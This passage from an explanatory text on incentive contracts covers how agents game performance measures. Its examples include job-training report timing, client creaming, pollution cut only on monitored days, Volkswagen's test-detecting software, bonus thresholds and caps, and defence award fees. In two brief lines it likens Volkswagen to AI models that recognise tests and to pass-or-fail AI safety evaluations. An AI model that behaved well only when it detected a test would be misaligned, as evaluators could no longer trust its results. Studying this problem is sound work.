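| Bonus rate (α) | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Effort on repairs | 3 | 1.08 | 3 |
| Effort on the other action | 0 | 1.44 | 4 |
| Score | 9 | 9 | 25 |
| Value to the city | 9 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Cost of effort | 4.5 | 1.62 | 12.5 |
| Surplus | 4.5 | 1.62 | −3.5 |
| Largest possible surplus | 12.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

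At the best rate, both contracts yield 36% of the possible surplus because the angle is about 53 degrees in each. Both also produce a score of 9, but the work is worth almost three times as much to the city under the first contract.

When inspections are unmeasured, everything the firm does is useful, so the city can pay the full rate and loses only the inspections that never happen. When relabelling raises the score, the firm puts more effort into gaming than into repairs. The city can discourage this only by paying less, which also reduces repairs. If it pays the full rate, repairs reach their ideal level and the score almost triples, but the result is not worth the effort, and the city and the firm together would have been better off without a bonus.

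A city that expects the gaming can recover the money, but not the wasted effort, by offering a lower fixed fee, which the firm will still accept if the bonus makes up the difference. The city would gain more from an audit that made relabelling less effective. If the audit halved what a unit of relabelling adds to the score, *g* would become (3, 2), and the contract would produce 69% of the possible surplus instead of 36%.

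The formula assumes that the city knows how easily the firm can game the measure. This is a strong assumption, because the firm may well discover a trick after signing and has no reason to tell the city.

An agency can raise its score without serving the goal by choosing when to report its results, a contractor by choosing which clients to take on, and a polluter by cutting emissions only when it knows someone is measuring. A contractor with a safety bonus may leave injuries out of the record. To tell gaming from real improvement, researchers need information that the agent had no reason to manipulate, or at least a pattern that honest work wouldn't produce.

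### Choosing when to report

Under the American Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, local agencies trained people for work and could earn awards for their results. The results counted when a client left the programme, and the agencies had some control over that date. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) used data from 1987 to 1989 to examine whether the agencies timed their reports to earn larger awards.

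In *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, Koning and Heinrich (2013) summarise findings that agencies were more likely to postpone the exit of clients who had done badly if the year was relatively unsuccessful. Agencies let more of these clients go in good years, when they were confident of reaching the minimum standard for an award.

Suppose an agency earns an award if at least 60% of the clients who leave in a year have jobs. In a poor year, 100 clients are due to leave and 58 have found work, so the agency would just miss the award. If it keeps five of the jobless clients enrolled, the rate becomes 58 out of 95, or 61%, and it earns the award. The next year, 70 out of 100 clients find work. With the five held over, who are still jobless, the rate is 70 out of 105, or 67%, which still meets the standard. The agency has earned two awards instead of one, though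 the same 128 people found work either way. If many agencies did this, their results would bunch just above 60%.

Better training wouldn't produce this pattern, because an agency trying only to help its clients would have no reason to let one person's exit depend on how the others had done that year. Courty and Marschke also tested whether the gaming did more than cost the government some award money, and found that it had a negative effect on the programme's true goal. As in Baker's model, the agencies seem to have spent resources on the score that they could have spent on the clients.

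*A General Test of Gaming*, by Courty and Marschke, proposes that agents are gaming a measure if its correlation with the true goal falls once payment depends on it, and reports evidence of this from a public organisation. Like Goodhart's law, the test doesn't distinguish gaming from neglect. The correlation can also fall for a benign reason: if the payment brings weak agencies up to the level of good ones, the real differences between them shrink, and luck accounts for more of the remaining differences in their scores. The test therefore works best together with direct evidence of what the agents did.

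### Choosing easy clients

Firms in the Dutch employment services that Koning and Heinrich studied had less reason to manipulate dates, because pay rose with each placement and there was no threshold to reach. But a firm can also score well by taking on clients who need little help, which is known in research on employment services as creaming. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) defines creaming as prioritising unemployed people with fewer barriers to work, and "parking" as deliberately withholding time and resources from people with more barriers. Parking is a form of neglect, while creaming is gaming to the extent that the government pays for jobs that the clients would have found without help.

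Between 2002 and 2005, the Dutch benefit administration assigned 243,830 unemployed or disabled people to private firms that were supposed to get them into work. Firms bid for groups of clients, knowing what type of client each group contained but not which individuals. Once a firm had the names, it could send back clients it considered unsuitable, although sending back too many put future contracts at risk. Because the administration recorded who was sent back, Koning and Heinrich could observe selection directly instead of inferring it from the results.

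In 2002 almost all firms had contracts that typically paid half the fee regardless and half when a client found a job. The government then moved some types of client to contracts that paid only for placements. By 2005 these covered more than half of all clients. Koning and Heinrich compared how outcomes changed for the types that moved with how they changed for the types that didn't. Their estimates, in percentage points, differ sharply between unemployed and disabled clients:

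| Effect of paying only for placements | Unemployed clients | Disabled clients |
|---|---|---|
| Sent back by the firm | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Did not start for other reasons | −0.1 | +5.5 |
| Placed in a job of 6 to 12 months | +2.3 | +3.3 |
| Placed in a longer job | +0.5 | −2.1 |
| All placements | +2.8 | +1.2 |

For the unemployed, the rise in placements looks like a real improvement, because firms turned away no more people than before. For disabled clients, firms sent back an extra 1.4%, which is a lot when the average across all groups was only about 2%. The 5.5-point rise in other clients who never started is harder to interpret, because some of them had probably found jobs on their own, though Koning and Heinrich think firms may also have discouraged people from taking part. The rise in placements for disabled clients was not statistically significant overall. They seem to have got more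 short jobs at the expense of long ones, although the evidence for the fall in long jobs is weak.

Sending back weak clients raises the placement rate among those who remain, even if the firm does nothing to help them. Koning and Heinrich adjusted for this, and their overall estimate of a 2.1-point rise in placements hardly changed when they removed the adjustment. A small change is expected because, if 34% of clients find work, as in the sample as a whole, sending back an extra 1.4% who would never have found any raises the rate among the rest by only about half a point.

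They had no records of how much help each client received, so they tested for parking less directly. If a firm concentrates on its most employable clients, those who find jobs should find them sooner. Among disabled clients who found work, time in the programme was about 17% shorter under the new contracts, more than the change in placement rates could explain. Parking is a plausible explanation, but the firms may also have become better at finding short jobs quickly. Across all clients, the test showed no sign of parking.

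A government can try to prevent creaming by paying more for clients harder to place. Britain's Work Programme, which began in 2011, did this by dividing participants into nine groups with different maximum payments. The groups depended on the type of benefit a person claimed, so each still contained easy and difficult clients who earned the provider the same fee. Carter and Whitworth quote the government's own evaluation, which concluded from qualitative evidence that providers were creaming and parking "despite the differential payments regime". One provider described sorting clients by traffic-light colour. Staff saw green clients once or twice a week and expected amber ones to do something at least once a fortnight, while a red client might get a phone call once a month. Such accounts illustrate how parking works but don't measure how many people it affected.

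Creaming is less widespread than this suggests. Koning and Heinrich cite work by Heckman and Smith on the American job-training programme, where factors outside the agencies' control affected which applicants got in more than creaming did. Koning and Heinrich also found no strong evidence in earlier research that social service providers routinely exploit their freedom to choose whom they serve.

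### Cleaning the air one day in six

An agent that knows when the principal is looking can choose to behave well only then. American counties have to meet national limits on particulate matter, such as dust and soot. If a county exceeds the limits, its factories face stricter permits, and the federal government can block its highway projects. Daily sampling is expensive, so many monitoring stations sample only every sixth day, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance.

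Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days at 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. The satellite passed every day and its data weren't used for enforcement, so nobody had a reason to cut pollution when it passed. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about the difference between a weekday and a weekend. The gap was over 7% when the county's reading for the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when readings were far below the limit.

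The comparison is convincing because weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to create one, either at stations that sampled every day or at more than 800 sites that monitored other air pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar but with no legal limit to meet. At 490 sites whose stations closed, the gap had averaged 2.1% while they were running. It disappeared after the closures because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and barely changed on the rest. The counties had therefore been suppressing pollution on monitored days, with little sign that they moved it to other days.

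The air was cleaner on monitored days, so residents got some benefit. But regulators treated each monitored day as representative of all six days. If particles near the ground varied in proportion to the satellite measure, a 1.6% gap between monitored and unmonitored days would make the official average about 1.3% too low, and a 7% gap would make it 5 to 6% too low. This error could decide whether a county close to the limit passed.

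It is less clear how the counties did it. Local governments can issue public warnings that urge people to drive less and save energy, and they have some discretion over when. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. But that is only about 100 extra warnings out of 6,232 over ten years, which can hardly explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many wood-product manufacturers. These manufacturers pollute heavily and often run below capacity, so they may find it easier to cut back for a day. Zou doubts that factories could have coordinated this among themselves, since they can't usually see the previous month's readings easily.

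In Baker's model, the calendar causes a severe distortion. If clean air on each of the six days is a separate action with the same value, only one of the six actions raises the score, so the contract obtains a sixth of the possible surplus. If the EPA picked the day at random and kept it secret, clean air on any day would be equally likely to count. On average, the score would then point in the same direction as the goal, and a county that didn't mind risk would have no reason to treat the days differently. The EPA chose a fixed cycle to avoid the administrative cost of a random schedule.

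Sampling more often also narrows the gap. At stations that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou did find a significant response at the stations in this group that were far from any station with daily sampling.

Some local governments may avoid bad air quality readings by shutting down monitors when they expect pollution. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether stations tended to shut down when the local government had issued an air quality alert, which showed that it expected dirty air. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Random breakdowns would not be more frequent on days when the stations' operators forecast pollution.

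### Building a car that recognises the test

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reports that the company admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles in the United States.

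Volkswagen's reward for passing the emissions test was access to the American market, not payment from buyers for a good score. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that American law requires an EPA certificate of conformity for every vehicle sold. Volkswagen could not sell a car that failed, and the test offered no extra reward for passing by a wide margin.

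Volkswagen's diesels met the standard in the laboratory, so repeating the official test would only have confirmed the result. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured the cars' emissions in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that emissions were elevated both in older cars and in newer ones with a different exhaust treatment, and that this led regulators to the software.

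Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can all raise emissions, so a higher reading outside the laboratory doesn't prove cheating. The road measurements showed that the test score was a poor guide to what the cars emitted, and the software showed that this was deliberate. Both kinds of evidence also matter for AI models that recognise tests, because a difference in behaviour doesn't by itself show that the developer intended it.

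In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled similar charges for more than a billion dollars, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Their software let trucks pass the federal tests while emitting up to three times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the highway. Laboratory tests put a vehicle through predictable conditions, and seventeen years later a manufacturer could still program a car to recognise them.

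## What do thresholds and caps on a bonus change?

Volkswagen's cars only had to pass an emissions test, and many bonuses also have a threshold, a cap or both. Two firms with the same contract can then have very different incentives, depending on the score each expects.

### Four firms on one schedule

Suppose the city scores its lift contractors out of 100 each year. A firm that scores below 80 gets no bonus. A score of 80 earns $50,000, and each further point adds $5,000, up to a cap of $100,000 at 90. Some government contracts set a minimum and a maximum fee in much the same way.

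| Expected score | Bonus at that score | Gain from one more point | Average gain when luck matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 79 | $0 | $50,000 | $7,250 |
| 85 | $75,000 | $5,000 | $4,750 |
| 91 | $100,000 | $0 | $1,750 |

The firm at 60 would have to gain 20 points to earn any bonus, so it will probably give up. The firm at 79 would earn $50,000 by gaining one point, so it has the most reason to game the score. The firm at 85 has a mild, steady incentive to raise its score. The firm at 91 has no reason to improve and could drop a point without losing any of its bonus.

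In the last column, the final score is equally likely to land anywhere within five points of the expected one. The firm expecting 79 has a 40% chance of reaching the threshold, and an extra point raises this to 50%, so the threshold matters much less to it. But the final score becomes less uncertain as the year goes on, and by the last week of December the firm may know that it stands at 79. By then it has little time to raise its score through honest work, but it can still relabel a few breakdowns.

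Firms can also gain by moving results from one year to the next. If the firm at 91 expects 79 next year and can hold back one point's worth of results, it loses nothing this year and earns $50,000 next year. A firm on course for 60 this year and 75 next year would get no bonus in either year, but if it postpones five points, it scores 55 and then 80 and also earns $50,000. The city receives the same total work whether or not the firms postpone any of it. If it paid a flat $2,000 for every point, neither firm would gain by waiting.

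### Moving results from one year to the next

Company accounts leave managers some room to do this. Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, studied 94 large American industrial companies, using data from 1930 to 1980. Their plans typically set aside a share of earnings above a lower limit for managers' bonuses. Standard Oil of California, for example, set aside 2% of the income that exceeded 6% of its capital investment. Thirty of the companies also had a cap. The bonus grew from zero at the lower limit instead of jumping, but the predictions are similar. A manager whose company is well below the lower limit, or above the cap, gains nothing by reporting more income this year and can be expected to push it into a later one. Between the limits, he can be expected to bring income forward.

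Managers can do this through accruals, the difference between reported earnings and the cash the business brings in. For instance, they have some choice over how to depreciate equipment and whether to speed up or delay deliveries at the end of the year. Healy found that accruals from changes in inventory raised earnings in 80% of the years when a company was between the lower limit and the cap, compared with 59% when it was below the limit and 69% when it was above the cap.

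Some of this could happen without any manipulation. If demand suddenly rises, a company's inventory falls, which lowers its accruals, and its cash flow rises, which could put it in the above-cap group. To account for this, Healy compared companies above their cap with companies that had similar cash flows but no cap. The capped companies had lower accruals in nine out of ten comparisons. When they were below their cap, they had higher accruals than the uncapped companies, again in nine out of ten, as one would expect if managers were moving income between years.

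The evidence on the lower limit is weaker. Among companies whose plans had no cap, those below the limit had income-lowering accruals in 62% of years, against 64% for the rest. This is the opposite of the prediction, although their average accruals were lower. Changes in formal accounting methods didn't follow the predicted pattern around the limits either, although companies changed their methods more often after adopting or modifying a bonus plan. Later results are mixed. In 1995 Holthausen and colleagues replicated only some of Healy's findings, and Gaver and colleagues found that managers evened out their earnings instead of making a bad year look worse.

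A sales team can shift the timing of real transactions as well as accounting entries. In *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, the working paper behind a 1998 article, Oyer examined American manufacturers. Their fiscal years don't all end in the same month, so he could separate the effect of the fiscal year from that of Christmas and other seasons. The manufacturers sold more at the end of the fiscal year than in the middle, and less at the beginning. In many industries average prices were also substantially lower towards the end, probably because salespeople offered discounts to close deals in time. But price changes don't explain the whole effect.

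A spike in sales before a deadline isn't proof of gaming, because sales would follow the same pattern if people worked hardest just before the deadline and rested after it. If customers instead bought in December what they would have bought in January, the company gained nothing and may have lost money on the discount. Steenburgh used data on individual salespeople at a company that sold durable office products, and concluded that lump-sum bonuses mainly made them work harder.

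### What happened when a company dropped its quota

The most direct evidence comes from an American contact-lens manufacturer that changed its contracts, which had paid salespeople a commission on sales above a quota, up to a ceiling. In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, Misra and Nair analysed three years of data on 87 of these salespeople. Sales were higher at the end of each quarter than at the beginning, although the company held its prices fixed and ran no extra promotions. Misra and Nair modelled how each person responded to the contract, then used the model to predict sales under other contracts.

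The company introduced a plan without the quota and ceiling at the start of 2009, and its revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. Rigoglioso (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Nair as explaining that under the old plan, people who had already made their quota and people who saw no chance of making it both had reason to postpone sales. These two groups correspond roughly to the firms at 91 and 60.

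Everyone switched at the same time, so there was no group on the old contract to compare with. Misra and Nair think the 9% may understate the effect because the new plan began during a recession. The result also doesn't show which change mattered most. Removing the quota got rid of the threshold, but it also stopped the company from raising a person's quota after a good quarter. Nair doesn't recommend that every company drop its quotas.

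A company can also help keep salespeople from giving up by shortening each period. *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* (Chung and Narayandas, 2016) reports a field experiment at a Swedish retail chain that replaced monthly quotas with daily ones for some of the sales staff. Their sales rose compared with a control group. One likely reason is that someone who falls hopelessly behind on a daily quota can start again the next morning instead of the next month.

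### When a good year raises the next target

A firm may also hold back because it expects the buyer to raise the target after a good result. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The buyer's motive is sensible, since past results show what the firm can do, but raising the target gives the firm a reason to hide its ability.

Suppose the city moves its whole schedule up by one point for every point a firm scores above 85. A firm that scores 88 instead of 85 earns an extra $15,000 this year. If it scores 88 again next year, it will get $75,000 instead of the $90,000 that the old schedule would have paid, so it loses the $15,000 it gained. The extra work this year only gets the firm that $15,000 a year earlier.

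CCU, the largest drinks company in Chile, has used almost exactly this arrangement. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) describes a bonus that starts at about 75% of a salesperson's monthly goal and stops growing at 125%. A formula sets the goal at 25% of last month's sales, plus 15% and 10% of sales in the two months before that, plus 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. Selling an extra 100 crates now therefore raises the next three monthly goals by 25, 15 and 10 crates and the goal a year later by 50, for a total of 100.

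Before August 2016, supervisors in some parts of the company set the goals, and some supervisors ratcheted them, raising them after good months, much more than others did. When the formula replaced these goals, ratcheting fell for some salespeople and rose for others. By comparing these salespeople, Bojilov and colleagues estimate that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by an average of 19%. They estimate that ending it would have raised sales by 34 to 39%, but treat this as an upper bound because no company can credibly promise to ignore what it knows about past sales.

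Daily records from after the change show that salespeople slowed down well before they reached the cap. When a salesperson started the day with 80 to 90% of the monthly goal met, that day's sales were 8.3% lower than when less than 80% was met. They were 18.1% lower just past the goal and 27% lower above 120% of it. The cap may explain part of the slowdown at the top, but it can hardly explain why the slowdown begins at 80%, where further sales still add to the bonus. In one document, the salespeople's union called the goals a "brake on sales".

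CCU may be an extreme case because it faces little competition for its workers. Bojilov and colleagues describe the earlier field evidence on lost output as mixed, and they cite a laboratory study by Charness and colleagues in which people held back only when there was little competition in the market. Someone who can take a good record to another employer has less reason to hide what they can do. By the same reasoning, a lift firm that depends on one city should hold back more than a firm that many cities want to hire.

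### The argument for a straight line

If people exploit the thresholds and caps in a bonus schedule, the buyer could instead pay the same amount for every point. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) proves that this is the best possible contract under certain assumptions.

Holmström explains the argument with a salesperson who makes either one sale or none in each of many short periods. More effort raises the chance of a sale. The salesperson sees the result of each period before deciding how hard to work in the next, and is paid at the end. He dislikes risk, but his attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much he has already earned. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion and write his utility as −exp(−*r*(*w* − *c*)), where *w* is his total pay, *c* is the total cost of his effort in money and *r* measures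 how much he dislikes risk.

With this formula, money he has already earned multiplies the utility of every future choice by the same number, so it can't change which choice is best. The principal doesn't mind risk, so she faces the same problem in every period. Her best solution each time is the same base payment plus the same fixed bonus for a sale. Added up over all periods, his pay is a straight line, α times the number of sales plus β, regardless of when the sales happened.

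A quota would give a salesperson reason to coast once he had met it and to give up once he was too far behind. Pay that rises by the same amount with every sale removes both incentives. If the periods are very short, the model becomes the one used to derive the formulas for the technician's bonus, in which the agent controls the average result and luck adds variation of a fixed size.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for a contractor. A firm close to bankruptcy is unlikely to treat a $50,000 gamble as it would in a good year. The agent in the model also can't change how risky his results are, while a real firm often can. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) reviews later models, in which the best contract depends on what the agent can control. In a model by Palomino and Prat, he chooses both the average result and its riskiness, and the best contract is a bonus with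 only two levels of pay. In a model by Hébert, he can choose any pattern of results at a cost, and the best contract resembles a stock option, which pays nothing up to a point and steadily more beyond it. But Edmans and Gabaix get similarly simple contracts without Holmström and Milgrom's assumptions about utility and luck, if the agent sees each period's luck before he acts.

Straight-line pay also doesn't fix a bad measure. The original lift contract paid $2 for every hour, and the firm could still earn more by relabelling breakdowns. The 1987 argument shows how to stop agents from exploiting the timing of their results, but it assumes those results are worth having.

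### What a cap protects the buyer from

Bonham (2019) points out in *Recognition Rules and Compensation* that thresholds and caps are still very common in executive bonuses despite the research against them. Companies may be slow to learn from it, but caps also have advantages that the 1987 model leaves out.

The simplest reason for a cap is that the buyer knows the most it can owe. With 20 firms on its schedule, the city can't owe more than $2 million. This matters more when the measure has no natural maximum, as with profits or money saved. A cap also limits what the buyer pays for luck. If a mild winter or a faulty meter pushes a firm's score up by ten points, the city would rather not pay for all ten.

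A cap also limits how much a firm can gain by cheating. A firm at 85 can gain at most $25,000 by inflating its score. But the cap doesn't reduce the $50,000 paid for reaching 80, so a buyer worried about gaming should probably worry about the threshold first.

Finally, a cap can reduce neglect. Once a firm has reached 90, moving a technician from repairs to inspections no longer reduces its bonus, though the firm still needs some other reason to inspect the brakes, such as pride or fear of a lawsuit.

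The drawback is that firms stop making an effort to score above the cap. The city loses little if the difference between 90 and 95 hardly matters to tenants, or if a score of 95 is more likely to come from doctored logs than from better maintenance. The cap is a mistake if further improvement is valuable and hard to fake.

### Pass or fail

A certificate is the extreme case, because its only threshold is also its cap. If the city replaced its schedule with a certificate worth $50,000 for a score of 80 or more, the firm at 85 would lose its reason to improve, and only firms near the pass mark would still have one. A safety evaluation for an AI model would work the same way if a developer earned money for passing but no extra money for a higher score.

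In theory, though, pass-or-fail pay can be ideal. If luck doesn't affect the score and the score measures exactly what the buyer wants, she can set the pass mark at the best level of effort, pay a fixed sum for reaching it and pay nothing otherwise. The agent then has no reason to do less and bears no risk.

Holmström describes a result by the economist James Mirrlees in which a pass mark works almost perfectly even when luck affects scores. Suppose a diligent firm scores 85 on average, a careless one scores 80, and luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. The careless firm is about 12 times as likely as the diligent one to score 70, and about 90 times as likely to score 60. Very low scores are therefore strong evidence of carelessness, though they are rare.

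The buyer can therefore set a low pass mark and punish failure severely. If carelessness saves a firm $10,000, a fine for scoring below 80 has to be about $29,000 to deter it, and a diligent firm would pay that fine about one year in six. With a pass mark of 70, the fine has to be about $470,000, but a diligent firm would pay it only about once in 740 years. Mirrlees proved that if there is no limit to how much a punishment can hurt, the buyer can keep lowering the pass mark and raising the fine to get as close as she likes to the result she would get if she could see effort.

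Holmström calls this example extremely unrealistic. A small lift firm would go bankrupt long before it paid $470,000. The scheme also relies on the firm choosing its effort once, without seeing how the year is going. A firm that checks its score in October and is safely above 70 can be careless for the rest of the year. If it can retake the test, or practise on a copy, it has even less reason to aim well above the pass mark.

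## What has performance pay done in government contracts?

Many American government contracts set a minimum and a maximum fee, with the fee varying linearly between them. Under others, officials decide the fee after judging the contractor's work. The government hopes that both arrangements will produce better or cheaper work than a flat fee would. Its auditors have compared many of these fees with the results.

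### Who pays when the work costs more than planned

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal spending for Congress. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), its audit of defence contracts, describes the main types of contract. They differ mostly in who pays for an overrun, the amount by which the final cost exceeds the plan.

- With a fixed price, the buyer pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. The contractor bears the whole overrun and keeps any saving.
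- With cost plus a fixed fee, the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee that they agreed at the start. The buyer bears the whole overrun.
- With cost plus an incentive fee, the buyer also reimburses the costs, but a formula lowers the fee as costs rise, so the two sides share the overrun.
- With cost plus an award fee, the buyer reimburses the costs and its officials set the fee by judging the work. An overrun costs the contractor something only if the officials mark it down.

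Suppose the government orders a radar under cost plus an incentive fee. The two sides agree on a target cost of $100 million, a target fee of $8 million and a contractor's share of 20%. In millions of dollars, the fee at a final cost of *C* is

fee = 8 + 0.2 × (100 − *C*), but never below 3 or above 12

If the radar costs $90 million, the fee is $10 million. The government pays $100 million in total instead of the planned $108 million, so it keeps $8 million of the $10 million saved and the contractor gets $2 million. The fee stops rising when the cost falls to $80 million and stops falling when the cost reaches $125 million. The table compares this contract with a fixed price of $108 million and a fixed fee of $8 million.

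| Final cost ($ million) | Profit at a fixed price | Fixed fee | Incentive fee | Rise in incentive fee if the firm saves another $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 38 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 80 | 28 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 90 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 110 | −2 | 8 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 125 | −17 | 8 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 140 | −32 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The contractor gains a dollar for each dollar it saves under a fixed price and nothing under a fixed fee. Under the incentive fee it gains 20 cents, but only while the cost is between $80 million and $125 million. A firm heading for a cost of $140 million would have to save $15 million before its fee began to rise, although the government most needs savings when costs are that high.

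Large overruns do happen. GAO describes a contract of this type for the LPD 17, a Navy transport ship, with a target price of $644 million and a projected overrun of at least 139%. Under the radar contract's terms, the contractor would have reached its minimum fee at an overrun of 25%. The minimum fee is useful because few firms would accept unlimited losses on technology that nobody has built. A fixed-price incentive contract is harsher on the contractor because it shares overruns by a formula only up to a ceiling price, and the contractor pays for everything beyond that.

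A contractor can also raise its fee without saving the government anything. It can game the measure by charging $1 million of its engineers' time on the radar to another contract that reimburses costs, which makes the radar look $1 million cheaper and raises the fee by $200,000. Or it can bargain for a generous target. If it expects the radar to cost $100 million but persuades the government to set the target at $110 million, with the same target fee, it earns $10 million instead of $8 million for the same work.

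### What the contractor knows about its costs

Bargaining over the target works because the contractor usually knows more than the buyer about what the job should cost. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed this advantage in 1986. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), written for Tirole's Nobel prize, sets out a simple version in which the final cost is *C* = β − *e*, where β is the firm's underlying cost and *e* is its managers' effort to reduce it. The government sees only *C*, so it can't tell an efficient firm that is making little effort from an inefficient one that is working hard.

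Suppose a radar would cost one firm $90 million to build and another $110 million, and either could cut its cost by $10 million with effort. The government doesn't know which firm it is dealing with. The inefficient firm would need a fixed price of at least $100 million, and at that price the efficient firm would do the work for $80 million and keep the $20 million difference. If the government reimburses all costs instead, neither firm tries to save, and the government pays $90 million or $110 million, depending on the firm.

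Laffont and Tirole showed that the government does best to offer a menu of contracts. Each firm states its expected cost in advance. The most efficient firm gets a fixed price, and firms that state higher costs get contracts under which the government bears part of any overrun and keeps part of any saving. An efficient firm that pretended to be inefficient would give up some of its savings, and the government sets the terms so that the firm gains nothing by lying. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, William Rogerson found that under certain assumptions, a simple choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement achieves at least three-quarters of what the best menu would.

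So the best contract for an inefficient firm gives it, by design, a weaker incentive to cut costs. Even a well-designed contract can therefore end with a high final cost, and auditors who judge contracts by their overruns may wrongly fault it.

### Why a buyer might want weak cost incentives

The radar maker could also cut costs by doing worse work. The contract can require good work if its quality can be verified. Otherwise, a firm that keeps more of each dollar it saves has more to gain from lowering quality.

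Suppose the firm can save $1 million by skipping tests without any auditor noticing, but expects the damage to its reputation to cost it $500,000 later. At a fixed price, it keeps the full $1 million, so it skips the tests. If it keeps only 20% of the savings, it gains $200,000, so it runs them. The weaker incentive also discourages honest savings. If eliminating $1 million of waste takes effort that the managers value at $400,000, they will do it at a fixed price but not for a 20% share.

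Laffont and Tirole found that concern for quality favours weak incentives to cut costs only under three conditions. The product must be what economists call an experience good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality before they buy it. The firm's managers must care mainly about the present, because otherwise the fear of losing later sales would protect quality. And the rule for reimbursing costs must be the government's only tool, so that the same rule has to encourage both low costs and high quality.

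The conclusion changes if customers can see the quality before they buy (a search good). Better work then sells more, so the government can reward sales to encourage quality and use the reimbursement rule to encourage cost savings. Concern for quality may still affect the cost incentive indirectly. In *Provision of quality and power of incentive schemes in regulated industries*, Laffont and Tirole conclude that whether it strengthens or weakens that incentive depends on whether quantity and quality are net complements or net substitutes. If a buyer who cares more about quality also wants more units, a saving on each unit is worth more in total, which favours a stronger incentive.

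A new weapon is closer to an experience good. The government signs the contract before the weapon exists, and it decides how many to buy, so sales are a poor guide to quality. But it tests weapons before accepting them, and the contract can include whatever those tests measure reliably.

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) considers a more drastic remedy: using government employees instead of a contractor. In its model, a private contractor has stronger reasons than an employee to look for ways to improve a service's quality and to reduce its cost, since it stands to gain more from its own ideas. But it typically cuts costs too far, because it ignores the harm to aspects of quality that the contract can't cover.

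They apply the model to prisons. A contract can specify the number of guards and the size of the cells, but it can hardly specify how well a guard calms a fight. Suppose a private prison can save $1 million a year by hiring less experienced guards. If the extra violence does $1.5 million in harm, the company still profits, but society is worse off overall. If the harm is only $300,000, the change is worth making, but the governor of a public prison might not bother. The argument for public employees is therefore strongest when cheaper methods do serious harm that the contract can't prevent, and when new ideas could do little to improve the service.

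Shleifer argues that competition, concern for reputation and the option of hiring a nonprofit strengthen the case for private provision. A prison company that expects to lose its contract after a riot has a reason to hire good guards. The nonprofit option is less reassuring, because the nonprofit nursing homes in Lu's study shifted their effort as much as commercial ones did.

Both results are theoretical and assume that the buyer sets the terms and then applies them. In practice, the buyer's officials may not do that.

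### Award fees that hardly varied

For its 2005 audit, GAO randomly sampled 93 contracts, including all of the largest, from 597 defence contracts with award or incentive fees that were active between 1999 and 2003. The Department of Defense committed $157 billion through such contracts in those years, about a fifth of its contract spending.

The department uses award fees when it can't reduce good performance to a formula. A board of officials reviews the contractor's work, typically twice a year, and recommends a fee to a more senior official, who makes the decision. The contractor can submit its own assessment and appeal the decision.

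GAO estimated that the contracts had paid $8 billion in award fees, and that half of them had paid at least 90% of the fee available so far. Contractors received 70% of the fee or less in only 9% of the review periods, and nothing in 1%, so the fee varied little and worked much like a fixed fee.

Four large development programmes received most of their fees despite rising costs and long delays:

| Programme | Rise in development cost | Delay | Award fee paid to main contractor | Share of available fee |
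|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 33 months | $203 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 27 months | $849 million | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 11 months | $494 million | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | 99.5% | over 12 months | $160 million | 74% |

The Joint Strike Fighter's figure is 100% even though its contractor didn't earn the whole fee in every period. The programme office moved any unearned fee into a reserve that the contractor could still earn later, so GAO left the reserve out of the fee available so far. The department objected that it was not obliged to pay out the reserve.

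An estimated 52% of award-fee contracts used this practice, called rollover, which gave contractors at least a second chance at $669 million. Officials defended it as a way to keep their leverage, and they had a point, since a fee that a contractor has already lost can't motivate it. But a contractor that expects a second chance has less to lose the first time. If it misses $1 million and has a 60% chance of earning it later, the failure costs it only $400,000 on average.

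### A buyer that pays regardless

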